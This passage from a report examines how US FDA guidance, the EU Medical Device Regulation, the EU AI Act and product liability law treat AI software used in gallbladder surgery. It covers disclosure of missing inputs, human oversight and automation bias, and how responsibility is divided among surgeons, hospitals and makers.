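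Software can count as a device because it supports urgent decisions, even if it never analyses an image. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly.

Suppose a program reads a patient's typed history and a radiologist's report a week before surgery, then lists ways to remove a bile duct stone in a patient who has had a gastric bypass. It could fall outside device regulation if the surgeon can check the basis for the list. A program that read the X-ray and gave advice during the operation would be a device, both because it analyses an image and because the decision is urgent.

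The FDA replaced the 2022 version of this guidance on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). According to Danzis and Dworkin's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the most consequential change is to the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version required a list of options, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This does little for programs that analyse surgical video, because they fail the first condition.

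A corrected version issued on 29 January removed leftover references to urgency from the explanation of the third condition, but urgency still counts under the fourth.

### What US rules say about missing inputs

The FDA's clearest advice on missing data in its 2026 guidance is for software that is not a device. It recommends that this software identify its required inputs and their quality, describe patient groups in whom its accuracy is untested or varies widely, and flag missing or corrupted data to the user. In one example, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows whether any expected information was absent from the patient's record. In another, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose which facts it uses, and the FDA would regulate it as a device.

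Makers of gallbladder software could follow the same advice, but the guidance doesn't require them to. The table shows what each of the main US documents covers and whether it is binding.

| Document | Applies to | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal labelling rules (21 CFR Part 801) | Medical devices | Yes | Directions, hazards and precautions needed for safe use |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices, 2025 | Medical devices that use AI | No | Inputs, effect of losing one, test data, results in subgroups, known limits |
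| FDA decision-support guidance, 2026 | Mainly software outside device regulation | No | Inputs and their quality, untested groups, missing or corrupted data |

The labelling rules require the maker of a prescription device to give practitioners the information they need to use it safely, but don't specifically require a list of what an AI program ignores. Federal law also treats labelling as misleading if it leaves out important facts. If a maker knew its program missed 40% of dangerous spots in inflamed tissue but published only the 10% miss rate for mild cases, the omission would be hard to defend.

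The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is much more specific. The FDA recommends that labels explain the effect of losing an input if the loss could stop the device from producing an output. It also recommends that labels report accuracy with confidence intervals and break down results by factors such as disease severity and equipment. The FDA wants makers to describe all known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning. Its example is training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Bile duct variants would be a close parallel in gallbladder surgery.

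Even the draft's list of label contents leaves out relevant facts the model never receives, although it includes a description of the inputs the model uses. A maker could disclose these missing facts under "known limitations", but the final version would be better if it listed them as a separate item.

The FDA's website still marked the document as a draft, "not for implementation", in July 2026. Michelle Tarver, who runs the agency's device centre, said in April that staff were considering public comments before issuing a final version, MedTech Dive reported. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

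In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which could include models that answer a surgeon's questions about the video. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A strongly worded instruction would count as riskier than a risk score. The FDA's discussion paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the agency to this approach.

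### What EU rules require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires instructions that state the device's purpose, the patients it is for, its remaining risks and limits, and what to do if a malfunction or a change in performance affects safety. It also prohibits makers from misleading users by failing to tell them about a likely risk. An outside body must generally assess software that informs treatment decisions before makers can sell it.

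Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that cover accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, input data specifications and performance in particular groups of people. This comes closer than the US labelling rules to requiring the model statement above, but it doesn't explicitly require a list of unused information either.

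Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and ignore, override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. That is a modest aim, given how often even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment.

The Act also requires hospitals to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose.

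The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The EU delayed them by a year in the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. The law firm Freshfields points out that the technical standards that makers need to show compliance were not going to be ready for the original timetable.

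The duties may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. The Act as adopted also largely exempts systems already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect, unless the maker significantly changes their design. A hospital that buys a program in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the protection of Articles 13 and 14.

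### Dividing responsibility

An injured patient may have a claim against the surgeon, the hospital, the maker or more than one of them. US courts generally ask whether the surgeon and hospital took reasonable care, and whether the product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. The table suggests who could most easily have prevented the harm in five invented cases, though a court might divide the blame differently.

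| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The surgeon knew about a duct variant but trusted a "safe" mark without checking | Surgeon |
| The maker knew that the program did badly on inflamed tissue and didn't disclose it | Maker |
| The hospital connected a camera that the maker had not approved | Hospital |
| The hospital received a safety notice and didn't pass it on to surgeons | Hospital |
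| The overlay froze and went on showing an old outline | Maker, or the hospital if it had failed to install a fix |

There is a good case for holding the surgeon responsible for the final decision. The surgeon knows about the bypass, can feel that the tissue is stuck, and can stop. If nobody had the duty to add these facts, everyone could assume that somebody else had added them. A surgeon quoted in *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) said that responsibility "at the end of the day falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, similarly said that doctors are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm.

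Even a surgeon who reasons well can cause harm if the maker has hidden a limit. In the earlier X-ray example, a surgeon who knew only the program's accuracy in mild cases would reasonably trust a "safe" mark on inflamed tissue and skip a needed X-ray. Blaming the surgeon for the injury would be unfair. But if the maker had stated that the program was untested on inflamed tissue, the surgeon would have had no good reason to apply the published accuracy figure to it.

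Responsibility also depends on how much time the surgeon has. A surgeon pressing on a torn artery can't review how a program reached its advice, and the FDA uses much the same reasoning when it treats software for urgent decisions as a device. A maker that designs an alert for such moments should expect people to follow it, and should test it on that assumption. The surgeon may still be responsible for an earlier choice, such as using the program on a patient unlike any in its tests, because there was time to consider that before the operation.

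The American Medical Association's policy places more responsibility on makers and hospitals than the licensing boards do. It says liability should create an incentive to prevent harm for whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent that harm. The association wants an organisation to bear the liability if it requires doctors to use a system and this stops them from reducing the risk. This seems fairer than always blaming the last person who treated the patient.

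In many US states, the maker of a prescription device usually meets its legal duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. A clear statement of limits can therefore move responsibility from the maker to the surgeon. That gives makers a reason to disclose limits, but also to give surgeons too many warnings. A maker that sells a program for gallbladder removal knows that some gallbladders will be inflamed, so one line in a manual shouldn't excuse it from testing the program on such cases or from putting a warning on the screen.

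Makers may need to warn hospitals as well as surgeons. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered the case of a patient who was seriously injured when a surgeon removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without a supervisor. The patient was obese and had had abdominal surgery before, and Intuitive, the robot's maker, had advised surgeons to avoid such patients in their early cases. The court ruled that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, because the hospital decides who may use it and with what training. The same argument applies to a hospital that buys an AI program and decides which surgeons may use it, although the case did not involve AI.

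Courts have decided far fewer cases about AI itself. When Mello and Guha reviewed American cases for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, they found so few on injuries from AI that they drew mainly on cases about older software. Congdon calls liability an open question, and the TruDi lawsuits have not yet resolved it.

The EU has gone further on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient still has to show harm, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. This should help when only the maker can explain what the program received and why it marked the tissue as it did.
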